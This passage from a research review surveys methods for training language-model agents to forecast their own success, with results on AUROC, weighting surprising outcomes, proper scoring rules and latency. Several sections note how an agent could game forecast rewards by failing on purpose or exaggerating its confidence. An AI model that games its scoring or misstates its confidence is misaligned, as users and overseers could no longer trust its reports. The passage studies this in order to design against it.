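The improvement came mainly from recognising hard tasks sooner. In a check without random sampling, the untrained agent gave exactly 50% as its chance of success at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, its first forecast separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70, before it had seen the result of any action.

To test whether the agent could also recognise a bad attempt, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. Over the first three steps, the AUROC for telling them apart was 0.61 before training and 0.59 to 0.66 afterwards. None of the four trained versions improved significantly on this measure, which Hathidara had chosen in advance as the main test. Only 15 to 20 of the 128 tasks had both successes and failures, so the test could have missed a modest gain.

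The difference makes sense because the task description is available from the start and is the same for every attempt. If all six attempts at a task fail, a lower forecast would have received a higher reward in each one, so the agent consistently learns to forecast lower for that kind of task.

Suppose an agent makes six attempts that begin the same way, and two succeed. Until the attempts start to differ, the best forecast for each is about 33%. Even after that, a random event may decide the outcome. If a robot's grip slips at step 20, no forecast at step 2 could have distinguished that attempt from one in which the grip held, so training can't remove all of the agent's forecasting error.

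A second live test, in TextWorld, gave a more hopeful but unclear result. On tasks with mixed results both before and after training, within-task AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps. But averaged over all of each agent's mixed tasks, it rose only from 0.48 to 0.51, and the control agent reached 0.52.

Better training labels might help. *Bongard* (2026) tries every legal action from a given state and trains the model on the resulting distribution of outcomes, which gives it more information than a single success or failure. This requires an environment that can return to an earlier state or calculate the outcomes exactly. *Divergent Paths* (2026) instead compares an attempt in progress with a few finished attempts at the same task, which a user with a new plan would not have.

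### Giving surprising results more weight

Another approach uses forecasts to guide training without rewarding them. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had a model label its own finished response a likely success, a likely failure or too uncertain to call. If it predicted success and failed, or the reverse, that attempt received extra weight in the next update, double by default.

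Accurate forecasts earn no reward, so the agent gains nothing by failing on purpose, but its forecasts aren't guaranteed to be honest. Zhang and colleagues expect them to improve because the same model acts and predicts, so changes to one ability affect the other.

The method was tested on OLMo-3-7B with science questions and tool-use tasks. The table shows how often, near the end of training, the model failed after predicting success.

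| Attempts with extra weight | Science questions | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 40.7% |
| Random | 33.3% | 36.3% |
| All failures | 25.0% | 39.3% |
| Surprising results, 1.5 times the weight | 20.9% | 36.2% |
| Surprising results, double weight | 23.9% | 33.6% |

Choosing attempts with surprising results worked better than choosing attempts at random, except on tool use at the lower weight, where the two did equally well. On science questions, though, giving extra weight to every failure achieved most of the gain without using a forecast. The measure also improves when an agent gets better at its task. For example, if an agent always predicts success, the measure equals its failure rate.

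In longer conversations with a simulated user, by contrast, the agent was more often underconfident than overconfident. Depending on the training method, it predicted failure but succeeded in 14% to 35% of cases, and predicted success but failed in only 4% to 5%. Another language model judged success, so the agent may have underestimated how lenient the judge would be. Still, the result is a reason not to train every agent to be less confident.

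In one of these tests, tripling the weight on surprises reduced failures after predicted successes to 2.5%, the lowest figure for that training method. But the agent moved towards predicting failure nearly every time, and its predictions were less accurate overall than with double weight. Offering only three possible answers is also too coarse for many plans, since a user may need to know whether "success" means a 60% or a 95% chance.

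### One score for a whole run

An agent that updates its forecast at every step needs a score for the whole sequence. Applying the Brier score to the average forecast can reward exaggeration. Suppose an agent honestly states 50% at the start and later learns that its chance of success is 90%. Reporting 90% would make its average forecast 70%, but reporting 100% would raise the average to 75%, which is closer to the true 90% and so gets a better expected score.

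Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid this by scoring each forecast separately and adding up the results:

$$\text{Score} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, S(q_t, y),$$

where $q_t$ is the forecast at step $t$, $S$ is a rule such as the Brier score with its sign reversed, and the weights $w_t$ are positive and fixed in advance. They prove that stating the true chance at every step gives the best expected score. The proof assumes that the agent's behaviour stays the same. In training it doesn't, so a reward based on this score would still need a large enough payment for success.

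Raghu and colleagues used the score to evaluate forecasts, not to train agents. On 201 simulated customer-service tasks, the model Gemma 4 31B nearly always put its chance of success at 90%, 95% or 100%. Rescaling its forecasts changed their AUROC by only 0.01 but improved the logarithmic version of the new score by 5.67 points. The rescaled forecasts were still barely better than stating the average success rate for every task.

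Raghu and colleagues' method also covers attempts that reach a step limit before finishing. In WebShop, 163 attempts finished and 145 ran out of steps. The unfinished attempts were about three times as long, but the agent's average confidence in the two groups differed by less than one percentage point. Scoring only the finished attempts would hide how little the agent's confidence differed between the groups. The method treats the outcome of an unfinished attempt as unknown because it might have succeeded with more steps. But when a feasibility estimate assumes a fixed step limit, running out of steps counts as a failure.

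Developers can train a separate forecaster instead of training the agent to forecast its own chances. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains one that reads the record of an agent's run, including the probabilities of the words the agent generated. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) uses a step-by-step Brier score for predictions of whether a robot will succeed. A forecaster that takes no actions can't improve its score by making the task fail, but it may need retraining whenever the agent changes.

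### New tasks, tools and delays

Learned calibration only partly carries over to new tasks. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on familiar questions and 0.21 on unfamiliar ones, which is better than the untrained model's 0.40 but would still mislead a user. The budget estimates in *BAGEN* also transferred poorly. Hathidara's results in TextWorld don't test transfer, because the agent trained there from the start.

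The evidence on new tools is more encouraging. Xuan and colleagues trained search agents on a fixed copy of Wikipedia and then gave them live web search. They report that these agents were better calibrated than agents trained only to succeed, with accuracy within one percentage point of theirs. However, this tests transfer only from one search tool to another. When the researchers trained an agent to use code, its calibration error on the hardest mathematics problems remained above 0.5.

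No published study appears to have varied latency or execution noise during training while also scoring an agent's forecasts of success. Schneider and colleagues trained agents against a running clock but did not ask for forecasts. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) adds random timeouts to tool calls, but it tests how well agents act, and the timeouts don't use up their action budget. An agent could therefore ignore the delay from a retry that would make a real plan late.

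An agent calibrated at one latency may be miscalibrated at another, as the ten-step plan with a one-hour deadline shows. Without latency, the plan has a 74% chance of success, and an agent trained under those conditions could learn to report that figure. With 30 seconds of latency per attempt, the chance is 20%. If the agent still reported 74%, its expected Brier penalty would be 0.45, compared with 0.16 if it reported 20%.

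Varying the latency during training would help only if the agent could tell how slow the current system was. If half the rollouts had latency and the agent couldn't tell which, its best forecast would be 47% every time, the average of its 74% success rate without latency and its 20% rate with it. That forecast would be calibrated on average but off by 27 points in both conditions. With a clock and a log of recent response times, the agent could learn to forecast the right rate for each condition.

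A direct test would therefore vary both latency and failure rates, show the agent its recent delays and errors, and count a late result as a failure. It would reward the agent for both success and accurate forecasts, then measure calibration at delays outside the training range. The forecaster for Omidi and colleagues' robot arm learned to allow for delay, but it only had to predict a single catch. A language-model agent would have to learn how delays add up over a whole plan, including the time it spends making the forecast.
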